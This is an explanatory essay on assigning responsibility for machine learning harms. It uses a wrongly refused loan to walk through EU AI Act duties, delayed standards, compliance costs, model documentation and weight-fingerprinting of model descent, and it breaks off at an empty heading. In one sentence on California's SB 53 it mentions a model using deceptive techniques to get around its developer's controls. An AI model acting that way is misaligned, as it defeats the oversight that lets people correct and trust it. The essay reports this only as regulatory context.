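# Technical research for meeting obligations and assigning responsibility in machine learning

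## Who owes what when a machine learning system is used?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use these programs to help make decisions about people. Lawmakers increasingly require the organisations involved to show how the programs work, keep people in control of them and answer for the harm the programs cause. Computer scientists have responded with methods meant to supply the necessary evidence, such as tests, logs, explanations and outside audits. How useful each method is depends on who owes what to whom, and on what "responsible" means in a given dispute.

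### How a model gets its rules

An ordinary program for screening loan applications contains rules that somebody wrote, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income". If the rule does harm, an investigator can find the line, and often the person who typed it. A learned model has no such line. Its developer (anyone who trains a model or builds a system from one) starts with a general formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and with a set of past cases. Each case pairs an application $x_i$ with a known outcome $y_i$, repaid or not repaid. Training is a search for the parameter values $\theta$ that bring the formula's predictions $f_\theta(x_i)$ as close as possible to the outcomes, on average:

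$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$, the loss, is a penalty that grows with the error. A computer adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. People choose the cases, the formula and the penalty, but they don't choose the resulting parameter values, of which a large model has billions.

Developers train language models in the same way, except that the data are text and the task is to predict the next word or word fragment. They then train the model further on sample answers, and on people's ratings of answers, so that it follows instructions. The resulting model can summarise a bank statement although nobody wrote rules for reading one. Companies buy it for that generality, which also prevents its developer from listing in advance what it will do with a particular statement.

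The search for parameters is only one stage of the work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which one group turns a vague aim into a task a computer can learn, and another picks the type of model, perhaps an off-the-shelf one from a different company. Developers then run the training many times with different settings and keep the version that scores best on some measure, such as average accuracy. Another group monitors the model once it is in use. So although the rules are learned, people make choices at every stage of the process. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies legislation partly on the grounds that often nobody can find out why a system produced a given decision, which makes it hard to judge whether it treated someone unfairly.

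### One refused loan

Suppose a model company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a credit-screening tool. The language model reads an applicant's bank statements and summarizes the income and debts, and a smaller scoring model uses the summary to estimate the risk of default. A bank deploys the tool and sets the level of risk above which it refuses a loan. A loan officer looks at the summary and the risk estimate and approves the decision.

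One applicant earns half her income from freelance work. The summary omits that income, the risk score is above the cut-off, and the officer confirms the refusal, even though the applicant qualified under the bank's lending rules.

The model company's training data may have contained few statements like hers. The software company may never have tested the tool on freelancers, or may have tested it and buried a warning in the manual. The bank may have used the tool on customers it wasn't designed for. The officer could have opened the statements with one click but did not.

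The EU's AI Act assigns these parties legal roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. The model company is the provider of the general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of the credit tool, and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer has no separate role and appears only as a person the bank assigns to oversee the system. The applicant is an "affected person".

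### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" has at least four readings, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility is the degree to which an act or omission made a difference to the outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame. The model company, the software company, the bank and the officer may all have some, since a change by any of them might have got the applicant her loan. Moral responsibility is about whether blame or praise would be fitting. Role responsibility comes with a position, such as the officer's duty to check the file, whatever happened in this case. Legal responsibility is what a statute, contract or court assigns to a party, who need not be to blame. Cooper and colleagues observe that people are sometimes held accountable for harm they did not directly cause, because they have the money to pay, can explain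 what happened or hold a certain office.

Technical evidence is most useful for establishing causal responsibility. Culpability, or blameworthiness, also requires a breached duty. Cooper and colleagues take this pairing of causation and fault from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The loan example shows that either can occur without the other. A client who labelled the freelance payments "transfer" contributed to the error but did nothing wrong. A software company that skipped its security tests breached a duty, but the breach did not affect this application.

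### Why blame is hard to place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, so that they could have avoided it by acting differently. They must have been able to know and weigh the likely consequences. They must also have acted freely, without coercion. Learned models mainly make the control and knowledge conditions harder to meet.

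Computers complicated both long before machine learning was common. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any one person. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she missed the signs of an overdose. Blame was hard to assign even though the machine's engineers had written its code themselves.

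The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a worse form of the problem. On his account, we hold a machine's makers and operators responsible because they can predict and control it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, and its maker cannot predict all of it, even in principle. Neither maker nor operator then has the necessary knowledge and control, and the machine itself cannot bear blame. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

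The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the loan. Nobody foresaw that this applicant's freelance income would be left out of the summary, but the software company could foresee that summaries sometimes omit income, measure how often, and decide whether to sell the tool anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this general foresight is enough for blame and whether better evidence could close the gap.

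Helen Nissenbaum's older diagnosis is less dramatic but more useful in practice. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she named four barriers that can keep people from being held accountable for harm even when they are at fault. She also co-wrote the 2022 paper, which applies these barriers to machine learning.

**Many hands.** The problem of many hands already had several layers in 1996. No single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a pre-trained model used as one component of a product is itself the work of many people elsewhere. Its makers design it for general use, and harm can arise when buyers put it to a specific use. If the model company never said what its model was unfit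 for, it may be partly to blame. The paper nevertheless calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". This is more an assumption than a finding, and much of the technical research on responsibility depends on it.

**"Bugs".** Software makers used to present errors as a natural hazard of programming, and in 1996 one could fairly call this an evasion. It is harder to dismiss when the errors are statistical, because specialists expect a model to make some mistakes and would be suspicious of one with perfect accuracy on its test data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it performs at that level in the clinic, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy drops, they can blame a bug instead of negligence or a change in the patients.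 The software company in the loan case could use the same defence. It excuses less than it seems to, because an average can hide a much higher error rate for freelancers, and because somebody decided that the system was accurate enough to sell.

**The computer as scapegoat.** People often blame a computer for a decision, as when a bank employee tells an applicant, "The system turned you down." Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions. Describing systems as intelligent and autonomous makes the excuse easier to believe. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves the obligation from people to technology.

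Software firms keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for them, typically in terms of service that customers accept with a click.

Cooper and colleagues' account of these barriers treats accountability as a relationship, an idea they borrow from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In his view, an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such a relationship has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Legislators can settle these questions by statute even if philosophers still disagree about blame.

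### What the law requires, and from when

Most duties in the AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's examples include credit scoring that denies people a loan, CV-sorting software and exam scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

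The table paraphrases the Act as it has stood since 27 July 2026, except in the last row, which covers California law. The wording for Articles 11 to 15 follows Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, and the wording for Articles 25 and 26 follows Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The wording on incidents comes from the European Commission's *Article 73*, and the wording on explanations comes from its *Article 86*. The wording on general-purpose models and Article 50 comes mainly from the overview in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

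| Duty | Who bears it | What the bearer must show | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Provider | Documents, ready before sale and up to date, that demonstrate compliance | High-risk dates |
| Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Provider | That the system can log events automatically over its lifetime, for tracing risks and monitoring use | High-risk dates |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | Provider | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | High-risk dates |
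| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | High-risk dates |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Provider | Declared accuracy levels and metrics; resilience to errors and attacks | High-risk dates |
| Supply-chain duties (Art. 25) | Anyone who rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system; earlier providers; suppliers | New provider: everything a provider owes. Others: information, technical access and help | High-risk dates |
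| Proper use (Art. 26) | Deployer | Use according to the instructions; competent overseers with authority; monitoring; logs for at least six months; notice to the people concerned | High-risk dates |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Art. 53) | Provider of the model | Documentation for those who integrate it | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
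| Disclosure and marking (Art. 50) | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Notice that a person is dealing with AI; marks on synthetic content; notice of emotion recognition; labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026; for marking by older generators, 2 December 2026 |
| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Provider | A plan, and data on how the system performs in use | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Serious-incident reports (Art. 73) | Provider | A report within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or critical-infrastructure failure | Formally 2 August 2026 |
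| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86) | Deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, where no other EU law gives that right | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Critical safety incident reports (California, SB 53) | Developer of a frontier model | A report within 15 days of discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 |

Articles 11, 13, 50, 53 and 86 create transparency obligations, duties to disclose, document or explain. Articles 14 and 26 mainly create control obligations, duties to make sure people can supervise, correct and stop a system. Logs, monitoring and incident reports serve both. According to Eduverse, a breach of most provider or deployer duties can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

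The articles on monitoring, incidents and explanations have formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026, because only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III moved to the later dates. But those articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the part that moved. On the most natural reading, they cover no systems until December 2027. The Act's duties toward the general public under Article 50 do apply now. The last transitional period, for marking the output of generators already on the market, ended on 2 December 2026, and the law firm Cobalt notes that Commission guidelines and a voluntary code are available to help with marking. Article 50 does little for the refused applicant. If she had chatted with an assistant on the bank's website, she would have been owed notice that it was an AI system, but the article doesn't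 cover a risk score on an officer's screen.

Another rule may keep her outside the high-risk regime permanently. Under Article 111, as it appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of the European Union regulation, once one unit has been lawfully sold in time, further units of the same type and model can be sold without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private banks. A credit tool first sold in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore be used to refuse people for years without any of the high-risk duties applying, whereas all of them would apply if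 the software company first sold its tool in 2028.

Even then, the duties do not fully match. The bank must explain its decision to the applicant, but the software company only has to describe features that help explain an output "where applicable". Article 12 requires logging but does not specify what a credit tool must log; the only minimum list is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and if the language model runs on the model company's servers, some of the most informative records may be outside the bank's control. As Eduverse reproduces the text, a bank that follows the internal-governance rules of financial law counts as having met its monitoring duty. But anyone who deploys a system to evaluate creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights, which most private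 deployers do not have to do.

Under Article 25, the bank would also become the provider if it put its own name on the tool, modified it substantially, or used a general chatbot to screen loans. The chatbot's original provider would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption resembles Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, because a sentence in the terms of use can release a company from having to help a customer who ignored it.

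In the loan case, the model company supplies a component, so the Act requires a written agreement specifying the information, access and help that the software company needs to comply. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine the same arrangement for a hiring tool. They conclude that the company that builds the high-risk system is ultimately responsible for compliance, but that much of the necessary technical information may stay with the company that made the model. As a result, the deployer struggles to oversee the tool, and the person it affects bears the consequences. Their work is a legal analysis and a checklist, so it shows where information can be missing but not how often this happens.

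California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is much narrower. It applies to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls counts too, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a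 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

A wrongly refused loan could not meet that definition, so neither the software company nor the bank would owe a report as builder or user of the tool. Under the EU's Article 73, the answer depends on why the refusal was wrong. The Act treats an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the tool drops freelance income in a pattern that amounts to unlawful discrimination, the software company must report the incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It must also tell the authorities before altering the tool in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If the summary misread one person's statements but infringed no right, nobody has to report it.

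## How can a legal duty be turned into a test?

Most duties in the AI Act state a result but not how to check it. Article 13, for example, requires the credit tool's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A test needs something to measure, people or cases to measure it on, a procedure, and a threshold for passing. The phrase "sufficiently transparent" doesn't specify what to measure or what the threshold is.

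Computer science has no standard measure of transparency that a legal test could adopt. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) observe in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that researchers have no agreed definition of transparency and no objective measure of its quality. Researchers use half a dozen related terms, such as explainability and intelligibility, sometimes interchangeably. Transparency can also depend on the audience. A chart of the scoring model's inputs might help an engineer but mean nothing to a loan officer.

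American credit law has a duty that is much easier to check. According to Bell and colleagues, a lender that refuses a loan must give a specific reason from a standard list of codes, such as "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances". An inspector can easily see whether a refusal letter contains a code. It is harder to find out whether the code is the true reason, and even a correct code may not help the applicant understand the refusal, so making the duty narrow enough to check also defeats some of its purpose.

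For the credit tool, the software company might read Article 13 as requiring that loan officers notice when a summary has left out income. To test this, it could plant omissions in 100 test files, give officers the files and the instructions for use, and require them to catch at least 90 per cent of the omissions. The results would be evidence of whether the requirement is met.

Suppose the officers catch 93 omissions in 100 files. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true detection rates compatible with that result) runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. The tool passes if the 90 per cent threshold applies to the sample, but fails if it applies to the bottom of that range. Article 13 does not set this threshold or specify missing income as the error that matters.

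Bell and colleagues argue that technologists should bear most of the responsibility for designing compliant systems, partly because they can do it at the lowest cost. That is a good reason to have them build the test, but a weaker reason to let them choose the pass mark, because the pass mark determines how many applicants are harmed by mistakes.

### Record-keeping as a worked case

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated the high-risk duties as a whole into checks. They grouped the duties into 11 requirements, split those into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 ways of verifying them. They drew these methods from technical standards, data protection law and an auditors' manual, and used scientific papers where those sources had too little detail. They call a check a "test" if it measures how a system behaves, and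 a "control" if it examines documents, procedures or organisational safeguards.

They also applied the scheme to a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. The table shows how they divide record-keeping. All four of their checks are controls. The last column adds, for comparison, a test that a system could fail.

| Part of the duty | What the assessor checks | Records for the Scania system | A possible test |
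|---|---|---|---|
| Operational logs | That a logging system is in place | Detections, rules that fired, explanations for reviewers, switches to a fallback | Stage a known attack and look for it in the log |
| Version control | That earlier states of the system are traceable and reproducible | Versions of models, rules, code and data, with approvals | Rebuild an old version and compare its outputs with the logged ones |
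| Dataset and model lineage | That records connect the model with its data | Links from raw network traffic to training data to the deployed model | Pick a deployed model and trace it back to the raw data |
| Deletion policy | That the organisation applies rules for keeping and deleting records | Retention periods, secure deletion | Search for a record that has passed its deletion date |

These tests can conflict. For example, an organisation that deletes personal data on schedule may be unable to rebuild a model it trained on that data. The Scania entries for record-keeping are also instructions, for example to maintain logs and define retention periods. They show that an engineer can fill in the scheme for a real product, but not that anyone inspected the records or found a fault in them.

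Across the whole scheme, 13 of the 66 checks are tests and the other 53 are controls. Only 10 of the 48 sub-requirements have a test. Human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping have no tests.

The labels "test" and "control" are applied somewhat loosely. In several "tests", the assessor only finds out whether somebody else has run one, as with red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Manual override counts as a control, although an assessor could test it by taking over from the system in the middle of a decision. None of the 66 checks has a numerical pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues say they don't mean the scheme to be prescriptive, and some duties are about paperwork, since the only way to check whether a company has a quality policy is to ask for it. But a system could satisfy most of the checks without anyone measuring how often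 it is wrong.

### What makes the translation hard

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) calls this kind of translation "operationalization", one of six "capacities" into which it sorts technical work that could support regulation. Four of them, assessment, access, verification and security, each apply to data, computing hardware, models and deployment. For example, checking a developer's claim about its training data is verification applied to data. The other two, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring (keeping track of the industry and its risks), apply across all of these.

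Deciding which systems a rule should cover is an open problem. Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for risk, as in California's threshold for frontier models. As with the American reason codes, the stand-in is easier to check than what lawmakers care about. Reuel and colleagues object that a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one, and that it's unclear whether operations spent on auxiliary steps should count.

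Standards are also often too general to support an objective assessment. Fairness, for instance, has several measures, and researchers don't know which one suits which setting. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 50 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 50. It would pass a test that compares error rates, which are zero in both groups, but fail a test that compares approval rates. Buscemi and colleagues' scheme checks only whether the developer applies fairness metrics across protected groups, so either test would satisfy it.

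Reuel and colleagues also ask how to respond to a flaw found in a system already in use. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid a use or shut the model down. If the model company shut down the language model behind the credit tool, every bank with the tool would lose it at once. If the company altered the model instead, the software company's test results would apply only to the old version. Reuel and colleagues want methods that limit the disruption from a shutdown, and they note that modifying a model makes research on it harder to reproduce.

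They warn against "techno-solutionism", which they define as relying solely on technical fixes for complex and often normative social problems, and say that it can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems to fix. Many of the tools in their catalogue are speculative, and some conflict with each other, since broad access to a system can make it less secure. They give the example of a licensing scheme that requires safety evaluations before sale. Because current evaluations are unreliable, the scheme might fail to keep unsafe products off the market while giving everyone a false sense of security. They write that even solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. In the fairness example, no further measurement could show which kind of equality the bank owes its applicants.

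### Which standards exist

The EU's main remedy for vague clauses is the harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

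In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service (2026). That October, they agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

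By 21 October 2026, only one of the standards, EN 18286, had been published. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for governing, documenting and controlling its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication in July, although Marcelin dates it to October. The announcement's claim that "This standard changes everything" seems optimistic, because a management standard can require the software company to have a procedure for setting error limits but is unlikely to settle how many missing incomes are too many.

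Two related standards for logging are in progress. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a shared structure for the information. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft requires risk management work to identify the events a system should log. So even the finished standard may leave the software company to decide whether "income missing from summary" should be logged.

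The cybersecurity standard is later still. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft reached the comment stage in May 2026, although it was due there in August 2025, and lists a publication date of January 2027. Marcelin reports that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

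These documents may contain the pass marks that the Act lacks, so it matters who writes them and who can observe the drafting. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What compliance costs

The European Commission published its own estimate with its original proposal in 2021. It estimated a one-off cost of 6,000 to 7,000 euros per application to meet the requirements, a recurring cost of 5,000 to 8,000 euros, and a cost of 3,000 to 7,500 euros to verify compliance. A company that bore all three would pay between 14,000 and 22,500 euros at the outset. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk.

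The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff defended the omission by saying that most companies making AI systems already have one. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included that cost and estimated up to 400,000 euros for a small business with one high-risk product, which the think tank CEPS (2021) called too high. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for an established supplier of banking software, but much less so for a start-up selling its first product.

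Even leaving this dispute aside, a study for the Commission estimated higher compliance costs than the Commission's own table. DataGuidance reports that the study estimated these costs at about 30,000 euros a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17 per cent of the investment in it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a range of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system. This range deserves less weight because it is second-hand and doesn't match the 2021 table.

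None of these figures shows how much time or money automation would save. Buscemi and colleagues identify tasks that a company might automate, but they did not measure the savings. Version control and lineage look like good candidates, because development tools can record changes as engineers make them, and software can check whether a log is complete. People would still have to spend time deciding what counts as an acceptable error.

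### Did the 2026 delay help?

The main argument for postponing the high-risk duties is that the standards are missing. A company that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to redo them once the official standards appeared. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) also projected savings of up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029, but for a package that covered other digital laws too. Eunews (2025) reported an expected saving of at least 225 million euros a year from measures that included simpler technical documentation for smaller companies.

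In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli disputes how much the standards mattered, since they are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways. But the Act legally requires enforcement bodies in the member states, and Caroli considers the delays with those bodies the bigger problem.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave providers more time. Raposo objects to the Act's design because the same standards must serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and few organisations are qualified to certify products under several EU laws at once. Providers that lack a standard in 2026 may still lack one at the new deadline, and the uncertainty favours companies that can afford lawyers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises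 the amendments as deregulation that reopened safeguards before they had begun to apply, and calls for timely work on standards instead.

The criticism that the burden stayed the same is mostly right. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal left the substantive obligations for high-risk systems unchanged. There was some procedural relief. The Commission proposed simpler documentation for smaller companies, and Raposo acknowledges that makers of regulated products can now combine their AI assessment with the one they already undergo, if they can find a qualified assessor. For the software company, whose credit tool is a stand-alone system, the delay helps most if the logging and accuracy standards arrive long enough before December 2027 for it to change the tool's design.

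## How can each party's contribution be documented?

The refused applicant's income was lost inside a product that several companies built. To find out whose work was at fault, an investigator needs to know who supplied the language model, who adapted it, what data they used and which version the bank was running. The companies know most of this when they build and deliver their parts, and recording it then takes much less work than reconstructing it later from the finished model.

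### Model cards and datasheets

Around 2018, researchers began proposing standard forms for documenting datasets and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which records who collected a dataset, how, and for what purpose. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which gives similar information about a trained model and includes its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people.

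Other templates soon followed. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) found that they ranged from one page to more than ten, and that some borrowed from nutrition labels and others from safety sheets for electronics. Most covered where the data came from and what the model was for. But developers had not agreed on which basic facts to disclose, and nobody had recorded what the people affected by these systems wanted to see.

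Raji and Yang valued the process of documentation as well as the document, because filling in a form prompts a team to think about risks. That may be true, but free prose is hard for an investigator to use, because a computer can't easily follow model cards from a product back to its components.

### Bills of materials

Software companies already list the components of a program in a machine-readable file called a software bill of materials. When someone finds a flaw in one component, companies can search their lists for every product that contains it. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. CycloneDX added models and datasets as types of component in 2023, with fields for the contents of a model card. SPDX added sections for both in 2024, so a company can record which dataset it used to train which model.

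Suppose the software company fine-tuned the language model, meaning that it trained the model further, on bank statements. Its CycloneDX entry for the result might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "statement-summariser",
    "version": "2.3",
    "supplier": { "name": "Software company" },
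    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "general-language-model",
        "version": "5.0",
        "supplier": { "name": "Model company" }
      }],
      "notes": "Fine-tuned on 40,000 bank statements"
    },
    "modelCard": {
      "considerations": {
        "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on freelance income"]
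      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "pedigree" field names the parent model and its supplier. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. For the applicant, the line about freelance income matters most. If the bank received that line with the tool, it had a warning. If the line was missing, the next question is whether the software company should have run that test.

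However, every line is the company's own statement. Software can check that a field is filled in but usually can't check that the entry is true. If the language model runs on the model company's servers, the software company has no file to hash, so it can record only a name and version number and has to trust that the model behind that name stays the same.

### What a signature proves

A supplier can protect a model's files with a cryptographic signature. It computes a hash of each file, collects the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key that only it holds. A bank that receives the model recomputes the hashes from its own copy and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the bank has exactly the files that the key holder signed. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this in 2025. The tool can also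 use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public register.

A signature prevents the software company from testing a repaired version after a complaint and passing it off as the one it sold, because the hashes would differ. But it does not prove who trained the model. A company could download someone else's model, sign it and present it as its own work.

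### How much developers disclose

These formats help only if companies use them, and public evidence on that is discouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no items about their disclosures. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

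The fall in scores probably exaggerates the change, because 55 of the items were new and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs was still among the three highest scorers in 2025, but it no longer published how much computation and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024.

Companies scored lowest on the information needed to trace a model's origins. On the 34 items about data, labour, computing and other inputs, the average score was 9.2, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. IBM's result suggests that the low scores reflect companies' priorities more than any technical obstacle. The index covers only public disclosure, and a paying customer may learn more under contract.

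Releasing a model's weights doesn't document its training data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

### Where the chain breaks

Even a careful record can lose its connection to a model when other people adapt the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file has a new hash and the parent's signature no longer matches. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, into one file with several parents. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, and its developer may have used the teacher only through a paid online service.

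In each case, the link to the original depends on what the person who changed it chooses to declare. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, have no documented parent. It also describes a dispute from July 2025, in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

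### Testing descent from the weights

An investigator who has two models' files can compare their weights to check whether one model descends from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model, along with a few summary statistics, and estimates the probability of descent. It identified the correct parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the scored test. None of 107 unrelated pairs scored above its threshold for a positive finding.

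Zero errors in 107 pairs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent, if the pairs are independent. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent and a company screens 1,000 models, 10 of which descend from its own. It should expect about 10 false alarms, as many as there are real descendants. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when the company already had a reason to suspect that model.

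The same tool can estimate the recipe of a merge. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the sampled weights of the candidate parents and $y$ those of the merged model, then most merging methods give approximately

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

and ordinary regression recovers the proportions $\alpha_i$. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still declined to certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were nearly identical and the merging method had added noise. It also needs a list of candidate parents, and an incomplete list can produce misleading proportions.

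*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) supports the basic approach, having compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified every related pair. It also proposes a separate test for weights that someone has rearranged to hide their origin. However, in *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs and found that earlier fingerprints struggled to tell unrelated models from models in the same series, which share a design and training method but differ in size. Their measure, based on how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer, separated the groups better. Similarity between models in a series can reveal a common maker, but it doesn't show that anyone copied weights.

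### Testing descent from the outputs

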